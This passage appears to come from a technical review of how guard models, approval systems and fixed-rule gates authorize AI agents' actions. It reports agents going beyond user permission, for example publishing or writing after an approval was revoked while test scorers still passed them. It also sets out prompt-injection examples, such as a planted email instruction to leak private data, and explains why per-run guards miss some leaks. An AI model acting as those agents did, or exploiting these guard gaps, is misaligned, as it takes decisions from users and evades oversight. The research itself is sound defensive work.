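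Of the runs in which an agent exceeded its authorization, 36.6% were on tasks without direct harm. Auto mode and Auto-review would probably allow many such actions, because auto mode blocks listed kinds of harm and Auto-review allows low-risk actions if its policy permits them. Zhang and colleagues regard exceeding a user's permission as a failure even when it is harmless, because it takes a decision away from the user. But a guard that blocked every harmless action that exceeded the user's permission would interrupt a lot of useful work, so it seems reasonable for guards to concentrate on harm and for developers to train agents to respect the user's permission when no harm is involved.

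The lower rate among agents that consulted the user remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and task type. This doesn't prove that asking prevents the problem, because agents may ask more often in situations where they would have been careful anyway. The simulated user also always refused forbidden proposals, while a busy person might agree without reading them. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

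People can disagree about what a permission covers even when they know exactly what happened. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 100 of the runs, and the model judge agreed with the human labeler about authorization in 97. In one of the three disagreements, a user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, along with a short memo. The human labeler thought this went beyond permission to send dates, while the model judge treated the extra details as context.

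Only one person labelled those runs, so the 97% doesn't show how often two people would disagree. Jing and colleagues had three people with security experience label 200 cases, and they disagreed on 14, even though each case came with a written policy and evidence. After they discussed those 14, the majority's answer changed in three. People would probably disagree more often about everyday requests, which come with no written policy. A more capable guard could not settle a case like the performance dates by reading the request more carefully, because the user never said whether the venue and city were included.

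## Approvals that do not match what is executed

Even when a guard judges a request correctly, the system can carry out something that nobody approved. The approval may be mismatched, meaning that it covers something other than the action that runs. For example, an approval request might leave out some of a command's arguments. The approval may also be stale, meaning that it was right when given but depended on facts that have since changed, such as the contents of a script. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists both among the ways an action can lose its permission before it runs. A more accurate guard would not solve either problem, because the guard made no mistake about the request it received.

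### Seventeen fixed flaws in agent products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analysed 17 security advisories for the code editor Cursor, the personal agent OpenClaw, and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws.

In twelve cases, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, an approval for a command in one folder also worked in another, and an approval for one machine let the action run on a different one. In other cases, the user had seen only part of the command.

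The other five involved stale approvals. Someone had edited a script or a configuration entry, redirected a folder link, or changed where the system looked for programs, and the old approval still counted. In one case, a queued action that had already been approved still ran after someone tightened the policy.

The vendors classified four of the five stale approvals as "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws, a standard category for programs that check a fact and then act after it has changed. They put none of the twelve mismatched approvals in that category, so a reviewer who looked only for timing problems would probably miss most of the list. In seven cases, the vendor fixed the problem by recording more detail with each decision or showing the approver more.

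These counts don't show how common such flaws are, because Santos-Grueiro selected advisories that fitted the problem, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. But other software has similar weaknesses. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited the approval mechanisms in frameworks that developers use to build agents. They could test eight mechanisms for whether the approved action was the one that ran. Three ensured this, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval.

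### What must be true when the change happens

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, makes the decisive check when an action takes permanent effect. Every service has a component that writes the record, sends the message or publishes the code, and this is the last place where the system can refuse. Such a component is a protected endpoint if it checks permission and makes the change in a single indivisible step.

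The endpoint needs at least one complete justification. Suppose an agent wants to publish a new version of a website. The justification can have five parts:

- a grant, which is an approval that is still in force and names the whole effect (the release manager has approved this release and has not withdrawn the approval)
- premises, which are the facts the approval relied on (the live site is still the version that the manager looked at)
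- dependencies, which are steps that must finish first (the tests have passed)
- a binding, which ties the request to the approved effect (the files about to go out are the ones the manager approved)
- eligibility, which means that the agent may still use this route (nobody has cancelled the release job).

A grant and a binding are always necessary, and each service's policy determines which other parts apply. The endpoint uses the binding to detect approvals that do not match the request. If the only justification covers ticket 42 and the request would change ticket 99, the endpoint refuses, even though the approval is in force and neither ticket has changed.

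The other checks are needed to catch stale approvals. Many services already refuse a write if the record has changed since the client last read it. This doesn't catch a revoked approval, because revoking an approval doesn't change the record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a version check of this kind allowed all 15 changes whose approval had already lapsed.

### Two true facts that authorize nothing

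The parts of a justification must also belong together. Suppose a manager approves closing a support ticket at version 7 (approval 3). A customer then adds a message, which moves the ticket to version 8, and the manager approves closing that version too (approval 4). She later revokes approval 4 but forgets to revoke approval 3.

| Justification | Is the approval in force? | Does it concern the current version? |
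| :- | :- | :- |
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

Software that checks each part separately finds a "yes" in both columns and closes the ticket. But nobody currently approves closing version 8. The mistake lies in the order of two quantifiers. Let ok(J, p) mean that part p of justification J is valid now. Checking the parts separately tests whether

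∀p ∃J ok(J, p),

which says that every part is valid in some justification or other. Commit-time authorization requires

∃J ∀p ok(J, p),

which says that a single justification has every part valid. In the table, this would be a row with two yeses. If approval 4 were still in force, its row would be enough, and the stale approval 3 would do no harm.

To enforce this, each service signs its claims together with an identifier for the justification they belong to, and the endpoint rejects any justification that mixes identifiers. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every change accepted under this rule has a live approval given for the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a version, that services issue claims honestly, and that they never reuse an identifier. In a test, the endpoint accepted a mixed justification only when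 Santos-Grueiro removed the rule.

None of the 17 advisories involved this error, which appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. But a guard model that reads a long conversation could plausibly make a similar error, because it may find an old approval in one message and the current state of the record in another. Some of auto mode's misses resembled this error, since the classifier treated approval of an earlier action as covering a new one.

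### What agents did when their permission changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop when they lose permission. Five models carried out 18 tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of those conditions changed. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice with the result of their preparation step, and others had a tool for checking the current status. In these runs, no protected endpoint would stop an unauthorized change.

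| Model | Completed without permission: no signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
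| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's misuse filter refused some of its requests.

The three strongest models almost always obeyed the rule when given a notice. Qwen did worse, mainly because in 12 of its 15 failures it sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive.

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not have known to stop, because its ordinary tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14, it could have found out by checking again, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. A status tool greatly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it. The tool helped Sonnet somewhat and made little difference to the other three models.

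In a second experiment, agents fixed a bug in an open-source library, tested the fix, and tried to publish it through a release service. After an agent had read the approval for publishing to production, the service revoked that approval without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each made four such attempts. When the release service checked only that the code was consistent, it published all 12 releases despite the revoked approvals. When it also checked the approval at the moment of publishing, it published none of them. With this added check, it still published all 12 releases in matching runs where the approval remained in force.

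That result follows from how the two services work, so the agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. The release instructions named a fallback, a staging site with its own approval, and the agents published there in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. None of them had checked the approval's status before trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs show little about how they would respond.

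Ordinary measures of success would not have revealed the problem, because the code in all 12 unauthorized releases passed its tests. Santos-Grueiro also added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In all three, four models made a change whose approval had been revoked, and the benchmark's own scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

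LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a tool call while a person decides whether to approve it. If the facts change during the pause, LangChain runs the approved call without checking again. The model gets no turn before the call runs, so even a perfectly careful agent could not prevent the error. All 28 writes that Santos-Grueiro tested in this situation went through without permission, and a protected version blocked all 28.

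An agent can also make its own approval stale. In another test, all five models put two writes to the same record into one message, and both were approved for version 7. The first write moved the record to version 8, so the second write's approval no longer applied, but LangChain ran the second write each time.

### Early checks, delay and assumptions

A guard's verdict always comes before the action, so an approval can lapse between the two. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a program that reread both the approval and the ticket just before writing stopped all 15 changes whose approval had already lapsed, but let through all 15 whose approval lapsed just after the check.

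An agent usually acts soon after a guard model's verdict, so this risk is probably smaller than when a person's approval waits in a queue for an hour. But the guard may rely on much older information. If a colleague withdraws permission in another system, the conversation the guard reads will still contain the original approval.

Checking within the write is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the record. The approval service then issues a reservation for one exact change, which can be used once, within a lifetime of τ. An unused reservation stays valid until it expires, even if somebody revokes the approval. If each clock is wrong by at most ε, the change can happen no later than τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued, or 1.002 seconds for a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond.

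Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures compare CommitGate with a simpler program that enforced the same rules and used the same reservations, so they don't include the delay from adding such checks to a service that had none.

Refusals may be a larger drawback. When 16 requests with approvals for the same version of a record arrived together, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the successful write had changed the version. In the LangChain tests, changing a field the agent had never read invalidated an approval, because the policy tied approvals to the whole record. Tying them only to the relevant fields would avoid many of these refusals, but someone would have to identify those fields correctly.

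The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The services that issue approvals and report facts must be trustworthy, the policy must list every fact that matters, and every change must go through the endpoint. When Santos-Grueiro made the component that looks up current facts return false ones, CommitGate's first check passed in all three test systems.

For coding agents, the hardest requirement to meet is that nothing bypasses the endpoint. A release service can block a release, but a shell command that Claude Code runs without a sandbox acts directly on the user's files, with no separate service in between to require approval. Commit-time authorization therefore suits shared services, such as ticket and payment systems, better than work on a user's own machine.

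The requirement for honest issuers also applies to a guard model if its approval serves as the grant. A protected endpoint can confirm that the guard approved this exact change and has not withdrawn its approval, but if someone misled the guard, the endpoint will still carry out the mistaken decision.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval that covers a whole tool allows a mismatch between what the user approved and what the agent executes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares this kind of approval with approval of a call with exact values. In its example, an agent reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply, and sends the reply. The agent's memory also holds private data that the task never requires it to send, and the email contains a planted instruction to send that data.

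Suppose Alice's approval allows the next use of the Send tool, whatever the message. If the agent obeys the planted instruction after she approves her reply but before sending it, the system lets the agent send the private data. This uses up the approval, so the system then refuses to send the reply Alice wanted. Allowing one message per approval limits how many messages the agent sends, but not which ones.

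If the approval covers only the exact reply, the system refuses the planted call unless the private data happens to match that reply. Either way, the attacker receives only the reply. Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle to show that an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages learns no more about the secrets than if the agent had ignored the planted instructions. The proof covers instructions that each ask for a single use of Send, and it assumes that the agent does not keep obeying them forever.

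An attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, because if it does, the planted call succeeds and the message goes out one step early. This usually reveals little. If the secret is a random six-digit code and the reply is a different six-digit number, the attacker rules out one possibility in a million. But if the secret is "yes" or "no" and Alice's reply is one of those words, the timing reveals the secret.

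Dongol's proofs apply to agents that fix their planned tool calls before reading any untrusted text. Claude Code and Codex choose their calls as they go, so the guarantee for exact approvals doesn't cover them. But the weakness of approving a whole tool doesn't depend on a fixed plan, so there is no reason to expect these agents to avoid it.

Everyday approvals often cover more than one exact call but less than a whole tool. When Claude Code asks permission to run `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves this choice as a rule that also applies to future sessions. Codex saves allowed commands in a similar way and may propose a rule that covers every command with the same beginning. OpenAI advises users to review these proposed rules carefully before accepting them.

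Such a rule can easily become stale, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, and the rule stays in place when somebody changes the script. Santos-Grueiro's scheme permits standing approvals only if the saved record covers the operation's full input and the system derives a new grant from that record for each exact action. Four of the OpenClaw fixes brought standing approvals closer to this by making them record the arguments, the program, the folder or the machine.

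### Approval for one exact effect and a limited time

A guard model's approval should therefore apply to one exact effect and then expire. The guard can't ensure this alone because it only returns a verdict, so the surrounding software has to store the proposed call, show the guard the stored copy, and run that same copy. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, attempts to change an action after approval always succeeded when the approval was not tied to the action, and never succeeded when it was.

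Whether the guard sees the actual call or only the agent's description of it also matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they saw the actual call. They also refused 16% of the harmless calls, mostly because the test materials contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. Auto mode and Auto-review both show the guard the proposed call, so the 30% refusal rate doesn't apply to them.

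Approving an exact command does not always determine its effect. If another process can edit the Makefile after `make clean` is approved but before it runs, the edit can change what the command does. To prevent this, the approval would have to include a fingerprint of the Makefile, so that any edit would invalidate the approval. CAPER avoids the problem for local files by running the command first and keeping the result that its approver assessed.

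*Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes an approval token that records the identity, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Codex already applies part of this idea when a user overrules Auto-review. OpenAI says that the user's approval covers one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused, in the same context, and that similar actions need their own approval.

The right expiry time depends on how quickly the system acts. When Santos-Grueiro sent 16 requests at once from a single program, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost none of the requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit. Giving each request its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% finished within the limit. Speeding up the steps between approval and action can allow a shorter expiry time, which leaves less time for the facts to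 change.

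## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An approval for one exact action doesn't limit what several approved actions do together. Suppose a user lets an assistant offer a client up to three free slots from her calendar. The assistant sends two slots on Monday and, when the client asks for alternatives, two more on Tuesday. Each message is within the limit, but the client now has four slots. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a compositional authorization failure, in which every action passes the guard's check but together the actions do something the user didn't authorize.

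### Keeping a running total

A guard can catch the fourth slot if it keeps a record of what the agent has already disclosed, and to whom. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a simple version for agents that send information to an outside planning model. Each kind of information has a weight that reflects how much it helps to identify the person or thing it describes. If Δₜ(o) is the weight of what the agent newly discloses about object o at turn t, the total is

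B(o) = Σₜ Δₜ(o),

and the system blocks any release that would take B(o) over a threshold. With a threshold of 8, disclosures weighing 2 and 3 would go through, but a further one weighing 4 would not. *PlanTwin* offers this as a practical rule and not as a full guarantee. One weakness is that information doesn't always add up so neatly. A date of birth and a postcode may together identify someone whom neither would identify alone.

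Some limits also depend on what the agent has read. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write the recipient into a rule beforehand, because the agent learns the name only from the transaction list. *Sapien* records tool results and permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the past week's transactions. To stop the agent from paying the same refund twice, the record would also have to include the agent's own payments.

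Auto mode and Auto-review might detect from the session that an agent has shared too much. But auto mode's classifier would have to recalculate the total disclosed at each check, and some earlier disclosures may have happened in another agent's session. A stored total is more reliable than this, provided every agent working for the user adds to it.

Pandey and colleagues tested how much this record matters. They gave Qwen3-30B, a small open-weights model, a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure, and ran it 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 runs with no guard and in 20 runs with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It never exceeded the limit with a guard that tracked total disclosure, and that guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs.

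The last result mostly confirms that the software works, since the guard refuses anything that would exceed the limit. The more useful finding is that checking intent barely helped, because each disclosure did serve the task. A second model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the 37% failure rate is weak evidence about other agents.

The guard should start its running total at the first step. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs of systems in which agents exchange messages. By turn 20, agents had disclosed a protected value through their behavior in about 32% of runs, up from 2% at turn 1. Of the 311 first disclosures, 188 came between turns 1 and 3, so a guard that started counting only when a session grew long would miss most of them.

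### A disclosure that depends on a hidden reason

A running total can't catch every failure of this kind. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant whose user has asked it to find a time for a team meeting. It is allowed to reveal when she is free, but not why she is busy. She is free at both 10 and 11. The assistant offers 10 if a busy slot elsewhere in her calendar holds an ordinary meeting, and 11 if that slot holds a confidential job interview.

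Both offers are true and within the user's consent, and neither mentions the interview. But the assistant's choice depends on the interview, so a colleague who knew how it usually chooses could learn something about the interview from an offer of 11.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a test in which a colleague called Jane wants a gap in a user's schedule, and the calendar contains entries such as "Oncology Follow-up / MRI Results". Claude Opus 4.7 gave Jane the busy times without the titles. Including a title would have been a much easier mistake to catch, because a guard could have detected it from that one message.

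*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules that apply to each run of a system separately from rules that apply to the whole set of runs it could produce. A single run can break a rule such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file." A rule that secrets must not affect what outsiders see applies to the whole set, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done with a different secret. The paper calls a requirement on the whole set a hyperproperty.

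For the assistant, the requirement is that two runs which agree on everything the purpose authorizes must disclose the same thing. To state this exactly, Pandey and colleagues define the following for a run t:

- low(t) is the declared purpose and the other inputs that are not sensitive.
- hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent may read, here the full calendar.
- D(hi(t)) is the part of that context the disclosure may depend on, here whether each slot is free.
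- obs(t) is what the agent discloses.
- α(obs(t)) is the part of the disclosure that matters to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers and any reason it gives.

A set of runs S satisfies the purpose requirement if, for every t and t′ in S,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

The two calendars have the same free slots, so the left side is true. The assistant offers 10 in one run and 11 in the other, so the right side is false, and the pair violates the requirement.

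### Why a guard that sees one run cannot detect it

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a guard sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violation of this requirement. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an agent that can produce only t.
2. This agent satisfies the requirement, because the only comparison is between t and itself, and t discloses the same as t.
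3. A guard that blocked t would therefore raise a false alarm against this agent. A guard that never raises one must allow t.
4. Since t could be any run, the guard allows every run, including both halves of every violating pair.

In the example, the imagined agent is an assistant that always offers 11, whatever is in the calendar. It leaks nothing, but it sends the same message as the leaking assistant. A more capable guard model would have the same problem, because the proof assumes nothing about how the guard decides.

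A guard built for one particular agent could block the offer of 11 if its designers knew that this assistant made that offer only when there was an interview to hide. But they could learn this only from the agent's code or by comparing its runs, which means looking outside the run that the guard is judging.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has some choice left. If the user's rule is to offer the earliest free slot, the calendar determines the correct offer. A guard can then check each offer against the calendar and catch an offer of 11 that the calendar doesn't explain. For routine tasks, reducing the agent's discretion in this way may be the easiest remedy.

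### Nine judges and six guardrails

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as guards on ten versions of the scheduling case, with three repetitions each. When the models judged the actions one at a time, eight blocked nothing in the 30 cases. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in three cases, but it also blocked a step in one harmless control case, so this was probably general caution. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, in which an injected instruction led the agent to forward data to an outsider.

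When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 cases and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17. The models had no reason to reject the single actions, since nothing in those actions was wrong, but most could recognize the violation once they had the second run. Pandey and colleagues report no results for harmless pairs, so the test doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

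They also surveyed six guardrails. They divided authorization failures into eight kinds and worked out from each published design which kinds it could detect. The simplest guardrail was a person approving each tool call, which they credited with none. The other five were research systems:

| What goes wrong | What a guard needs to detect it | Designs that cover it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An action falls outside the user's task | The user's intent | Task Shield, RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides, SafeFlow |
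| The agent uses data labelled for another purpose | Purpose labels | RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides, SafeFlow |
| An output comes from a forbidden source | A record of where each value came from | RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides, SafeFlow |
| One disclosure exceeds the user's consent | The terms of that consent | CaMeL, Fides, SafeFlow |
| The agent uses delegated authority without a fresh check | The current state of the delegation | CaMeL, Fides, SafeFlow |
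| Several disclosures together exceed the consent | A running total | Fides, SafeFlow |
| A labelled value reaches an output where it is not allowed | A record of data moving between domains | Fides, SafeFlow (with some false alarms) |
| A disclosure depends on a hidden reason | A second run to compare | None |

Pandey and colleagues did not run any of this software. They credited each design with the most it could plausibly do, so bugs could make the real coverage worse. The finding in the last row is the most certain, because the theorem rules out detection by any of these systems unless they compare runs or accept false alarms. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper on Fides, acknowledges the gap. Fides tracks labelled data as it moves between tools, but an observer who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions.

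The survey did not cover Anthropic's auto mode or OpenAI's Auto-review. Each company describes its system as judging an action from the current session, so the theorem should apply to both.

### How often disclosures depend on hidden context

The theorem doesn't establish how often real agents do this. Pandey and colleagues ran the scheduling task 80 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing only the hidden reason, and found no leak.

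Results from less restricted tasks are more worrying. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants answer routine messages about travel, meals and lodging, with and without a sensitive fact in the user's stored records. Another model then read each reply and tried to guess the fact. In their example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, without mentioning the illness.

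Even when told not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol let the reader infer the sensitive fact in 25.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 16.3%, though they stated it outright in fewer than 1%. A case counted as a leak if the reader could guess the fact within three tries from any of five replies, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The rates subtract guesses that succeeded without the sensitive records.

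A guard could flag some of these replies from the text alone. But a request for a low-salt meal may only reflect the user's taste, and Huang and colleagues could attribute the clues to the sensitive records because they compared the replies with the second set. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that harmless-looking replies can depend on a secret in the model's context, and that a judge reading only the text missed most of these cases.

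### Accepting false alarms

The theorem doesn't rule out a guard that can have false alarms, because such a guard can enforce a stricter rule than the one people want. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, notes that all monitors of single runs that are said to prevent information flow work this way. One of his examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file, so the monitor needs to track only whether a read has happened.

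Such a rule would stop the scheduling assistant's leak by blocking every proposal it made after reading the reasons in the calendar. That would be acceptable for an agent that seldom needs to read anything sensitive, but this assistant reads the whole calendar to do its job, so the rule would block nearly all its useful work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* rejects the stricter rule for this reason.

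A guard could instead block only the runs that look suspicious, but this helps only if runs that leak look different from runs that don't. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) analyzes this problem using the same kind of bound that Fei and colleagues proved for forged records.

Suppose there is an interview half the time. An honest assistant offers 10 or 11 at random, equally often, while a leaking one offers 11 when there is an interview and 10 otherwise. Both send the same mix of offers, so a guard that blocks every offer of 11 stops half of each assistant's messages.

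A guard can do better when leaking runs look different from safe ones, but the models Xu tested often failed to tell them apart. In Xu's experiments, an assistant answered requests for a personal detail, sometimes with another customer's data. In the most obvious version, the leaked value was the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but nine language models averaged only 60.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the seven models Xu tested further, adding one sentence telling them to check the type raised accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may need less prompting.

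### Specifying what the purpose authorizes

Comparing runs requires someone to choose D and α. This can be hard even in the scheduling case, where free and busy times are a familiar category. For example, someone has to decide whether the assistant may avoid a slot just before a medical appointment to give the user time to travel. If it may, D has to include something about appointments, and the offers will reveal a little about them. The theorem holds for any choice that leaves the agent some discretion, but the choice determines which runs count as violations.

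A poor choice of α can make a leak appear where there is none. Pandey and colleagues' first analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a statistically significant signal that persisted across repetitions. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word, and the signal came from an incidental difference in phrasing.

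In Xu's tests, judges that compared only the requested detail across two runs caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Judges told to look for any difference between the runs caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because a model's wording usually differs from one run to the next.

### Comparing runs of an agent that behaves randomly

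Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an assistant might offer 10 in one run and 11 in the next with the same calendar. Under the formula above, this would be a violation even though nothing has leaked. Pandey and colleagues therefore propose instead that, for such agents, the hidden reason must not change the probability of any disclosure.

No finite number of runs can settle this with certainty. Suppose an assistant offers 11 in 50% of runs when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and in 60% when it is an interview. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

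√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n) = 0.7/√n.

The 10-point difference is twice its standard error after about 200 runs of each kind, and a one-point difference would need about 20,000. A developer testing an agent before release could feasibly do that many runs, but a guard deciding whether to send one message hardly could.

Ordinary use also produces few suitable pairs of runs, because two real sessions rarely match in everything except the hidden reason. A guard that relied on them would have to store past runs and, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains, keep checking new ones against a growing collection. A thousand runs make 499,500 pairs. A more practical approach is to create the second run by giving the agent the same task with the hidden context changed.

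Some defences against prompt injection run the agent a second time. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request in the second run and raises an alarm if the agent still makes a similar tool call, since the call must then come from something the agent has read. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead weakens any instructions in the outside content and blocks calls that the agent no longer makes. It used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. Neither system looks for disclosures that depend on a hidden reason, but they suggest that a second run is practical.

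The guard has to execute the second run, because a model that only predicts it does much worse. Xu's judges scored 50.4% when told to predict the contents of the other run and compare them with the real one, and their predictions were right only 1.2% of the time. They scored 90.0% with an executed second run and the same comparison rule, and 65.8% with the second run but no rule. These results are a reason for caution about guards such as the one in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which asks a judge model whether the agent would still have made a call if neutral text had replaced a suspect source.

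Preventing the dependence may be easier than detecting it. When the agent writes the proposal, the software could give it only the free and busy times, so the reasons for them could not affect the result. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes *AirGapAgent* as similarly limiting the private data available in a conversation. The scheduling agent would lose some useful judgement, because it could no longer avoid putting a team meeting right after a difficult interview.

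## Fixed rules and data-flow tracking outside the model

A program can compare two account numbers to check whether a payment is going to an approved account, and no planted text can change the result. Checks like this don't need a guard model. But somebody has to write the rule, and it can only use information the program can read in the tool call.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Developers usually build an agent with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. The model can call only the tools that the developer lists in the framework. This limits the kinds of action the agent can take, but it doesn't determine whether a particular call is acceptable. For example, a shop's agent may need a refund tool but be allowed to refund only certain amounts to certain accounts. Deciding whether to allow a given refund requires per-call authorization, a check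 on an individual tool call with its actual values.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of two widely used frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a tool call against a policy before running it.

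LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by the name in the model's output and run it with the model's values. LangChain usually checks the form of those values, such as whether an account number is a string, but an attacker's account number would also pass this check. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and an access key with restricted rights. Within those limits, the model sets the amount, the customer and the currency.

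These findings concern defaults. A developer can add a check or require human approval, and Stripe's own servers may apply further checks that the audit did not cover. Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as the developer's job to close, not as a vulnerability in the products, but a developer who leaves it open is in the same position as Tymshare.

The gap probably matters most for low-cost models. In a related test that Mellafe Zuvic summarizes, planted instructions were made to look like a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the forbidden action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

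### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a small program that checks each call before the tool runs. Suppose a shop's agent can change the account that receives the shop's income, and a planted instruction leads it to propose `update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")`. ScopeGate applies five checks in order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. It lists this one, so the call continues.
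2. Authorization: any restricted value must be on its approved list. The only approved account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call here.
3. Money ceiling: if the call moves money, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency: some calls need a key from trusted software that identifies the request, which limits accidental or malicious repeats.
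5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses every call that has not passed all the other checks, including any call that causes an error in ScopeGate itself.

In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code changed the account, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call.

Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 disguised or malformed calls, some with invisible characters in the values, and none got through. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker for 40 rounds and was told the reason after each refusal. It proposed an unauthorized action in 29 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked all 29. In a payment test, Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate blocked all 10.

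ScopeGate also blocked none of 10 harmless calls. A sample that small is compatible with a false-block rate as high as 28%, but because the rules are fixed, the rate in practice depends mostly on whether the approved lists are complete.

The tests exposed a bug in ScopeGate's own prototype, which refused a payment if

amount > ceiling.

Computers have a special value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Every such comparison with NaN is false, so the prototype did not refuse a payment of NaN. The corrected version allows a payment only if

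0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling,

which is also false for NaN, so ScopeGate now refuses. Planted text can't change a fixed rule, but the rule's author can still get it wrong.

ScopeGate checks a value without checking who chose it. If the shop had two approved accounts, planted text could lead the agent to switch payouts from one to the other, and ScopeGate would allow the change. Its published procedure also doesn't add up amounts across calls, so ten refunds just under the ceiling could all pass. A running total would solve the refund problem, but preventing the account switch would require a record of where each value came from.

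### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy must not change during a conversation. Otherwise, planted text that leads a model to propose the attacker's account could also lead it to add that account to the approved list, and the check would then approve the account.

This requirement is easy to meet for a shop's payouts, where the policy is a short list. A general assistant may receive thousands of different requests, and nobody can write rules for all of them beforehand. Some systems therefore let a model draft the rules and use ordinary code to enforce them. The risk depends mainly on what the model reads while drafting.

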